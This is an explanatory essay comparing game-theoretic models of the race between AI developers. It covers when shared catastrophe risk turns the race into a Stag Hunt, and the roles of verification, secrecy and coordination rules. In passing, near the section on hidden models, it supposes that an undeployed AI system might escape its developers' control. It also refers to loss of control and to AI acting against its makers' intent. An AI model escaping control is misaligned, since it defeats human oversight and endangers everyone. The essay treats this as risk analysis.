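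Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. These returns can deter a country from breaking away if steady progress is worth more than breaking away. In the example with c = 1, breaking away is worth 1 more than restraint if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, steady progress needs to be worth only about 0.11 more per round to offset that gain. At a 50 percent chance, it needs to be worth 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

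The condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma implies that cooperation gets easier if the first country's advantage shrinks, if cutting corners buys less speed, or if both countries come to see the danger as larger. Abraham and colleagues focus mostly on perceived danger, and cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where enemies restrained themselves because they recognised a common danger. They also want ways for each country to verify what the other is doing, because in every version of their model a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

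A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China, starting from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each side's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential and other systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. The two RAND papers differ on repeated play, which can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, but in both, a large enough shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

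### How high the danger has to be

In the first RAND model, somebody always develops AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead gives each side the choice to build or not to build, as in the earlier table that combined the prize with the danger. Both sides get 0 if they pause, and a side that builds alone gets an average of

(1 − p)W + pD.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this is more than 0, because you would then want to build even if you were sure that your rival had paused. If it is less than 0, the game is a Stag Hunt. Writing |D| for the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the two are equal when (1 − p)W = p|D|, which gives a threshold of

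p = W/(W + |D|).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, which is close to Ash's figure. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The earlier tables used W = 10 and D = −100, which puts the threshold at about 9 percent. They described a Prisoner's Dilemma because p was only 5 percent. This is the same game with p at 20 percent and L still at −10:

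| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| You build | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

A developer whose rival holds back would now lose 12 by building, so it prefers to hold back too.

The threshold doesn't contain L because it compares two situations in which your rival has held back, and a rival that isn't building can't beat you. So however terrible losing the race would be, that alone can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the essay, nuclear deterrence, which Ash contrasts with AI, is also a Stag Hunt. Each country would rather not strike if the other doesn't, but is slightly better off striking first if the other is going to strike.

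L does affect whether both sides would rather race than have nobody build. If L is 0, as in a winner-take-all market, two developers who race each expect a payoff of (1 − p) × 5 − 100p, which is positive when p is below about 4.8 percent. Both then prefer the race to a mutual pause, so neither has any use for a treaty. Game theorists call this Deadlock. With these numbers, the developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if p is between 4.8 and 9.1 percent.

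The essay applies its threshold to people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, Sam Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis has called it probably "non-negligible". The essay assumes, conservatively in its view, that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and concludes that by the executives' own estimates an agreement with China should be possible. However, that ratio is a guess, and the executives may weigh the outcomes differently. One reader replied that winning could be better than a catastrophe is bad for somebody who expects it to decide how people use the resources of the whole universe. An executive might also hope, the reader added, that fast progress would cure ageing in time to save his own life. If W were twice |D|, the threshold would be 67 percent.

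The prize for winning may be smaller than assumed, which would lower the threshold. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that talk of a race treats an advantage "on the margin" as if it were decisive. If W were 1 instead of 10, and D were still −100, the threshold would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent.

### The case that AI was never an arms race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, worked out a similar result nearly four years before the LessWrong essay. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) compares three games. The first is an arms race like the one in the LessWrong essay, except that a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the second, which Grace calls a suicide race, everyone loses if anyone builds. The third combines them: if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10, and otherwise the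 arms race goes on as before. In this third game, a side that builds alone loses 1 on average, because it gives up 1 to build and is equally likely to gain or lose 10. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does.

In the third game, a lone builder loses on average whenever the chance of doom is above 45 percent. The threshold would be 50 percent if building carried no penalty of its own, since winning is worth 10 and doom is worth −10. Grace made up the numbers and didn't claim that the real chance of doom was that high. Grace concluded only that people shouldn't assume that AI is an arms race, or that a selfish developer would gain by going faster.

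Writing for Time in 2023, Grace added that one party can win an ordinary arms race, whereas "with AI, the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by walking carefully, but one of them thinks of sprinting for fear that somebody clumsier will sprint first.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without having a good reason to, in answer to the common objection that companies and countries plainly are racing. Grace compares the situation to several cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't mean yours should. This matters because developers use the race to justify putting other people at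 risk and to explain why they don't try to negotiate.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about governments in *The Manhattan Trap*. Some Americans favour racing because they believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a race is also likely to provoke a war between great powers or end in a loss of control, so the same beliefs are reasons to cooperate. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt.

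### How much trust a pause needs

A Stag Hunt makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one. If each side expects the other to race, both will race, because neither gains by stopping alone. In the table with p at 20 percent, a developer that stops while its rival continues sees its payoff fall from −20 to −28.

A developer that is unsure about its rival has to weigh the two possibilities. Suppose it thinks that its rival will hold back with probability q. With L = −W, as in the essay, holding back is the better bet if

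q > (1 − p)W/(p|D|).

The table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better bet. It is calculated from the essay's payoffs, but the essay doesn't include this calculation. With p at 20 percent, W = 10 and D = −100, the probability that the rival holds back, q, must be above 40 percent. If the developer thinks its rival's two choices are equally likely, holding back is the better bet only if p/(1 − p) is more than 2W/|D|. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, p must then be above about 18 percent, compared with 10 percent for the game to be a Stag Hunt.

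| Probability of catastrophe | Catastrophe 9 times as bad as winning is good | Catastrophe 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Building is always better | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 25% | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

Ash's worry about losing matters again here. If L, the payoff for losing, were −30 instead of −10, with p at 20 percent and the other payoffs unchanged, the developer would need 57 percent confidence in its rival instead of 40 percent. The worse losing would be, the more a developer has to trust its rival before pausing makes sense.

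The two sides may also disagree about p, the chance of catastrophe. Suppose you put it at 20 percent and your rival puts it at 2 percent, with W = 10 and D = −100 for both. Your rival believes it would gain by building alone, so it will build whatever you do. If you know this, your best reply is to build too, even though you expect to lose 20. A race can therefore start when only one side is optimistic. Even if both sides privately think the danger is high, this doesn't help unless each knows that the other thinks so.

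Progress on safety can make a pause harder to sustain for the same reason. Two rivals who put p at 10 percent have a reason to keep to a pause, because either would lose 1 on average by building alone. If research during the pause brought p down to 8 percent, building alone would gain 1.2 and both would build, for an expected payoff of −8 each instead of the 0 they would get by pausing. A treaty that relied only on fear of catastrophe would be weakest after early progress on safety, and would need penalties for cheating until the danger had become very small.

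### When one builder makes another more dangerous

In the essay's model, building is always the best reply to a rival that builds. It gains you (1 − p)(W − L)/2, and D cancels out because you face the same danger whether or not you build. The continuous-time model *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on the same cancellation and treats the rival's racing as given. But the danger cancels only if a second builder adds nothing to it.

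*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A player gains 1 by starting it and nothing if only the other does. Either process alone causes the same expected damage to both players. Conitzer shows how much depends on whether a second process adds to that damage. In one case, the damage from the two processes adds up. In the other, the second process adds none, because such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

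| Expected damage from one process | Damage adds up | A second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Stag Hunt |

When the damage adds up and is as high as 1.5, starting the process hurts a player more than it helps, whatever the other player does, so neither needs reassurance about the other. Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two cases.

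To explain how anyone could end up racing in the Stag Hunt, Conitzer imagines two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one candle will burn it all down. Neither would light a candle if he lived there alone, but if the other is lighting them anyway, he may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks they might get into this position by habit, because they had always burned small, harmless candles until one day the shops sold only very large ones. AI companies are likewise used to everyone pushing ahead, and may go on expecting it after the systems become far more dangerous.

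The LessWrong essay's payoffs give a similar result. If the payoffs are W = 10 for winning, L = −10 for losing and D = −100 for a catastrophe, and one builder creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a developer that holds back while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −19. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so their payoffs average zero without a catastrophe, and each expects to lose 100 times the combined probability of catastrophe. Building is then the worse choice if the combined risk is above 19 percent. Two independent risks of 10 percent combine to exactly 19 percent, so if the risks are independent and each is above 10 percent, a developer should hold back even if its rival builds.

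Smaller risks can lead to a different game. If one builder creates a 5 percent risk and two create 20 percent, building alone has a payoff of 4.5, but joining a rival that is already building lowers your payoff from −14.5 to −20. Each developer wants to be the only builder, but not the second. Game theorists call this Chicken, and whoever commits first has the advantage. Abraham and colleagues considered Chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they assumed that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or two, and they list this among the assumptions that could change the game.

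Holding back can also reduce the rival's risk. In one of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. Grace found plausible-sounding cases in which you should put everything into safety even if your rival puts everything into speed. In the table with p at 20 percent, suppose that your safety research would halve the danger from your rival's AI. Holding back and sharing the research would then raise your expected payoff from −28 to −19, slightly better than the −20 you would get by racing. The rival would have to use the research, though, and a rival racing hard might not want to spend the time.

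### Pausing without giving up the prize

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a level of 0.85, which reflects the 15 percent risk mentioned earlier. If both make the same choice, a state that is ahead by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A higher σ makes the lead matter less. A state that races against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to its Δ. For two equal states, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, and to 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

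A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so when the advantage is 1 the loser gets nothing. The formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, each state prefers to pause if its rival does. Above the higher one, each prefers to pause whatever its rival does. For equal states, the results are:

| σ | Winner's advantage | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is always better if C is above |
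|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold Preemption, because both states race there. The region between the thresholds is Trust, a Stag Hunt, and the region above both is Safe Harmony. More uncertainty makes a pause easier, as luck did in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps.

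A fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, σ is 0.1, the winner's advantage is 1 and C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does. The state behind would win only 12 percent of the time if both paused but 38 percent if it alone raced, so it races because it considers the better odds worth the danger. A leader could therefore be sincere about pausing and still face a rival that has no reason to pause.

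These thresholds are much lower than the essay's. With a 15 percent risk, a mutual pause in the essay is stable only if a catastrophe is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, whereas 1.6 times is enough in the hardest case in the table. The thresholds differ because a side that pauses in the essay gives up the prize, while in the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that both pause still have an even chance each of winning safely. Their moratorium is in effect an agreement to build superintelligence slowly, and the model assumes that going slowly removes all the danger. If a pause only reduced the risk, the case for it would be weaker.

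Roussel and colleagues conclude that there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing because people are more worried about losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, government action and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows concern about the danger, but the model depends on how governments weigh the danger against the value of winning, which the polls didn't measure.

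### Small risks and hidden projects

A sceptic who thinks p is small can accept all of this arithmetic and still think the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If p is 1 percent, a catastrophe has to be more than 99 times as bad as winning is good before a mutual pause is stable, and if p is 0.1 percent, more than 999 times. Someone who thinks that developers can control advanced AI and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage has a coherent reason to race. Their disagreement with people who want a pause is about the facts, and neither side can settle it by arguing over whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

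The sceptic also argues that verification would fail. Ash thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, and a breakout of the kind Aschenbrenner describes could be over before inspectors noticed it. The essay agrees that verification is the hard part. Abraham and colleagues say that mistrust is likely to persist without verification, and that a threat to punish cheating is useless if nobody can detect it.

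The lower p is, the more reliable inspections have to be. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and p is 25 percent, a developer needs to be only 33 percent confident that its rival is holding back before holding back itself. Even poor inspections might provide that much confidence. If p is 10 percent, the developer needs to be certain, which no inspection could make it. Extra competitors make a pause harder to sustain, because it fails if any one of them builds. If four rivals are each 80 percent likely to hold back, and decide independently, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

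Grace thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate. No treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, because they know it would be bad for them. If governments believed that building superintelligence would probably kill their own citizens, most of them would leave it alone for the same reason. Countries have also held back from technologies that might have benefited them, such as human cloning and the genetic modification of people, often without any formal agreement. These cases show that restraint is possible, but none of the technologies offered a country the power over its rivals that some governments expect from AI.

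## Whether rivals who watch each other would slow down

In the payoff tables above, each developer chooses once whether to build or hold back. Real developers can adjust their speed month by month in response to one another, so if one slows down, its rivals might too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange. By July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), America's AI leaders were coming to agree that they might soon need to slow down and that no single lab could risk doing so alone.

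Three recent economic models differ on what rivals who watch each other would do. In one, two firms can keep to a safe pace because they share the danger. In another, three labs race even though all of them would do better under a common speed limit. In the third, making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

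There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks them at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both keep pace with the safety threshold. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

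Suppose the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate x is worth 1/(r − x) today. The hazard works like extra discounting, because each year of profit arrives only if the firms have survived. Starting level with each other at the threshold, each firm's payoff is

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

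Pacing is at least as good for both when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. They do better by pacing if the yearly danger is at least that large.

For example, let α be 50 percent a year, β 40 percent, r 15 percent and g one half. Racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by pacing if the hazard is above 5 percent a year. Pacing is worth 10 times the current year's profit, while racing is worth 12.5 times that profit if the hazard is 3 percent and 5 times if it is 15 percent.

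This condition compares two futures in which the firms behave alike. Whether they would pace depends on what each could gain by acting alone, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are both at the threshold move along with it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it catch up. If the firms are level above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is too far behind to be worth waiting for.

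Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With a constant hazard, this lower cutoff is also the condition for both firms to prefer pacing. A firm that races while its rival paces faces the same hazard as if both raced, and it earns at least as much because its rival is no further along. A firm will therefore not keep pacing if mutual pacing is worth less than mutual racing.

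Racing is also an equilibrium for hazards up to a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If you lead, are at the threshold, and are sure your rival will race whatever you do, slowing to the threshold's speed avoids the hazard only until your rival passes you. Meanwhile you give up profit growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because your rival's progress still hurts you. Slowing down while your rival races is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α. In the example, the two cutoffs are 5 and 25 percent a year.

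| Hazard per year | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 15% | 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 2.9 | 10 | No | Yes |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a Stag Hunt. Both want to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That loss, though only about 1.5 percent, is enough to keep the race going.

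If the hazard isn't constant, the cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

Starting late can make pacing impossible. In the example with a hazard of 15 percent, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause for up to about 4.6 years while safety catches up. If the wait would be longer, they prefer to race, because they would face the danger throughout the pause without earning any growth.

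Faster progress on safety makes a race easier to prevent. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 25 percent to 2 and 10 percent, and a hazard of 15 percent would rule out the race. In the one-shot game, progress on safety could undermine a pause by making it more attractive to build alone. When rivals watch each other, it also lets firms that pace grow almost as fast as firms that race, so they have less to gain by breaking away. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low levels of danger even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

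When there are two equilibria, the model doesn't predict which one the firms will end up in. It also assumes that everyone can see exactly where the safety threshold is, which nobody can do for real AI systems. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits in a catastrophe. If they also cared about other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

When the hazard lies between the cutoffs and r + λ is less than α, as it is in the example, there is an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. They take turns developing above the threshold, each accepting some danger during the other's turn. Profit-seeking firms that cooperate perfectly might therefore still choose some risk of catastrophe.

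### What rivals can hide

A firm can only respond to progress it can see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model and its rival finds out. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the whole delay to build a lead, and its rival can't take the lead back by racing later. If the delay is a year and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the lead is half a year of full-speed work.

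If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, the longest delay that pacing can survive rises steeply with the hazard. With the numbers used above, it is about six months if the hazard is 6 percent a year, about a year at 7 percent, and five years at 15 percent. Secrecy is therefore most likely to undermine pacing when the danger only just outweighs the profits from racing.

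Many AI researchers expect secrecy of this kind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and 20 percent expected public release. One participant pointed out that a lab could sell a smaller model trained to imitate its best one, so even a new product might reveal little about the lab's best model.

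Outside evaluators working at the companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to this. However, in their model a hidden system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. A real system might escape control or help its developers do something reckless before deployment, so secrecy could be more dangerous than in the model.

*Racing to Ruin* looks more closely at how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. In this model a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where going further would raise a firm's profits by a smaller proportion than the hazard it would add, even if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows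 that its rival will notice and want to stop too.

If firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain. In the paper's main numerical example, this happens when noticing takes more than 15 periods on average. The threshold is this high because the example assumes a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in every period that the race continues.

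The paper then supposes that a firm's rival might never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. If each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and the other numbers stay the same, the outcome depends on how long a firm takes on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If this takes more than about 2.3 periods, both can still agree to stop on a set date. Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, that plan fails because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first is worth the risk, since a willing rival will follow almost immediately.

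Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. A treaty with fairly quick inspections that were still not quick enough could leave each side waiting for the other to go first. Fudenberg and Koh find that this problem arises only when firms have little trust in each other.

### Why three labs race in Gan's model

In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into making models more capable. They keep that share throughout the takeoff period, which runs from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. When the labs race, the share is 50 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' total payoff, the share would be 0.06 percent, the probability about 6 percent, and the takeoff period 69 months instead of 18.

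The difference comes from what a lab gains and loses by taking one more month. At the racing speed, a month's delay by all three labs would cut the total hazard over the period by 8.3 percentage points, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. But a lab that delays alone would cut the hazard by only a third as much, about 2.75 points, because it removes only the danger from its own research.

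The delay also means that lab receives its payoff a month later, which lowers the payoff's value by 0.25 percent. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize, which is worth as much as everything else the three labs have at stake combined. This lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The total loss of 2.75 percent exactly equals what the lab gains in safety, so it has no reason to slow down any further.

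Under a common rule, the labs all slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Each month of delay loses them only the 0.25 percent from waiting, and they get the full reduction in hazard. They keep delaying until another month would remove only 0.25 points of hazard.

Two forces therefore push the labs to race. The labs are competing for the prize, and each ignores two thirds of the danger it creates because that share falls on its rivals. Gan measures how much each force contributes by removing it from the model.

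| What drives the labs | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to justify the same risk, so even a modest contest has a large effect.

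The 65 percent given earlier for the contest's share is the average over the two orders. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent in one order and 20 percent in the other, an average of 44 percent, so the ignored danger accounts for more than half of the gap. A policy that weakened the contest, for example by shrinking the prize, would do more good if the danger is high than if it is moderate.

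### What Gan's fitted contest can and can't show

Gan assumed that racing labs would choose a research share of 50 percent, then set the effect of a head start on a lab's chance of winning to produce that share, rather than measuring the effect. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore can't be evidence that real labs will race this fast, or that the prize is the reason.

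With the strength that Gan chose, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. This is far from winner-take-all, so the model can produce an extreme race without an extreme prize.

The results depend heavily on how much a head start is assumed to matter. If it mattered half as much as assumed, the labs would put 8 percent of their compute into research, the takeoff period would last about 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81 percent.

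No strength of contest fits if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. In either case, labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest, because the danger each lab takes into account is too small to justify waiting. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk from AI. Those surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier, but if their numbers did apply to Gan's scenario, the contest wouldn't be needed to explain the race.

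### One careful lab, open publication and the White House accord

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs unilaterally cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

Gan's result is less encouraging than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that credibly promises to go slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others, though a large one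 still makes them slow down somewhat.

Publishing all findings immediately would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. It would remove the contest, and because each lab's research would move every lab forward, each would also take into account all the danger it creates. Removing the contest alone would leave the labs at 55 months. However, foreign rivals could read the findings too.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It could still make the race safer if the audits led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If they also followed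 a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would bring the probability down to about 4 percent.

A rule that extends the timeline from 18 months to 69 may be impossible to keep if foreign developers don't join. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than 12 months. It gives a research share of 7.7 percent and a 47 percent probability of catastrophe, which is much better than racing but leaves most of the danger in place.

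The model makes some simplifying assumptions that might matter. Labs earn nothing from customers along the way, and the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Each lab also keeps the same research share throughout, so it can't start fast and slow down as the danger grows, or speed up to punish a rival that breaks a promise.

### Why fear of coming second removes the value of waiting

Economists who study investment would expect people facing a dangerous and uncertain project to wait. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a factory that is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60. Building now gives an average profit of 20. If the company can wait a year to learn the factory's value, it will build only when the factory is worth 180, for an average profit of 40. Economists call the right to invest later a real option. Waiting becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows, because waiting lets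 the company avoid it.

If a rival is certain to seize the market during the year, waiting is worth nothing, and the company should build now for the 20. In this example, the company should wait only if the chance that its rival will move first is below 50 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, applies this reasoning to two countries that could each deploy AGI. Waiting gives them more time for safety research, which makes AGI more likely to be safe. But the first country to deploy gets nearly all the value, while a catastrophe harms both countries equally.

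Suppose the first country to deploy AGI gains 10 if the AGI is safe and spends 1 on deployment either way. There is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. The country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it expects −20, so it does better by deploying even though it expects a loss.

The expected loss of 20 from catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, as it did in the one-shot game. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A country prefers to go first whenever 80 percent of the value of AGI exceeds the cost of deploying it, which means any value above 1.25. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. Between these values is the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though their expected payoff is negative.

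If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the top of this region would rise from 26.25 to 51.25 and the bottom would stay at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore gives countries no reason to hold back and only adds cases in which they rush into a bad bet. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to avoid the disaster, so a worse disaster gives it more reason to wait.

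A country's confidence in its own safety work makes the race worse. If the first country thinks its own AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance, its payoff from going first exceeds its payoff from waiting by 12.5 instead of 7. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, that advantage grows to 17.5. The shared danger then speeds up the race, because each country believes it is protecting everyone by building AGI first.

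Tan expects a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, to have little effect on the race. It might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out. It could help indirectly if it persuaded governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, or require the winner to share its gains. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of the value of AGI for the race to slow to the pace that is best for both countries together.

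Tan's thresholds compare deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of risk. The model leaves out what a country would gain if both waited and used the time to make AGI safer, which is the case where waiting matters most. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for later work. The cancellation result therefore holds for a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but we can infer little from it about a country that thinks its rival might wait.

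### When a shared danger restrains rivals

Tan doesn't calculate how much trust a pause needs, but the earlier calculation also works with Tan's payoffs. Suppose both countries get 0 when both hold back. If the catastrophe costs 100, holding back is better for you when the chance that your rival will too is above 35 percent. If it costs 200, the threshold falls to 17.5 percent. The size of the catastrophe matters again, and a worse one makes restraint easier. This explains why the cancellation effect and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can both be right. Shared danger can give you a reason to slow down if that might also slow your rival, but not if your rival will go ahead regardless.

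Gan's labs are between these cases. Under the common rule, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times what it gets when all three race, so all of them want the rule. But by Gan's formulas, if two labs keep to the rule and the third secretly races at a 50 percent research share, the third lab's payoff rises by about 40 percent compared with the common rule, because it is almost certain to win the prize. If the other two found out at once and raced as well, its payoff would fall by about 70 percent. Being able to see and respond to a rival's speed could therefore lead all the labs to keep an agreement that they would otherwise break.

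The threat works only if the other labs discover the cheating early enough to catch up, and after a year they may be too far behind. The threat must also be believable, since racing again would bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it is believable up to the upper cutoff, because each firm prefers to race if its rival is racing. Above that cutoff, the danger is enough to make pacing worthwhile without a threat. No threat helps below the lower cutoff, because both firms prefer the race.

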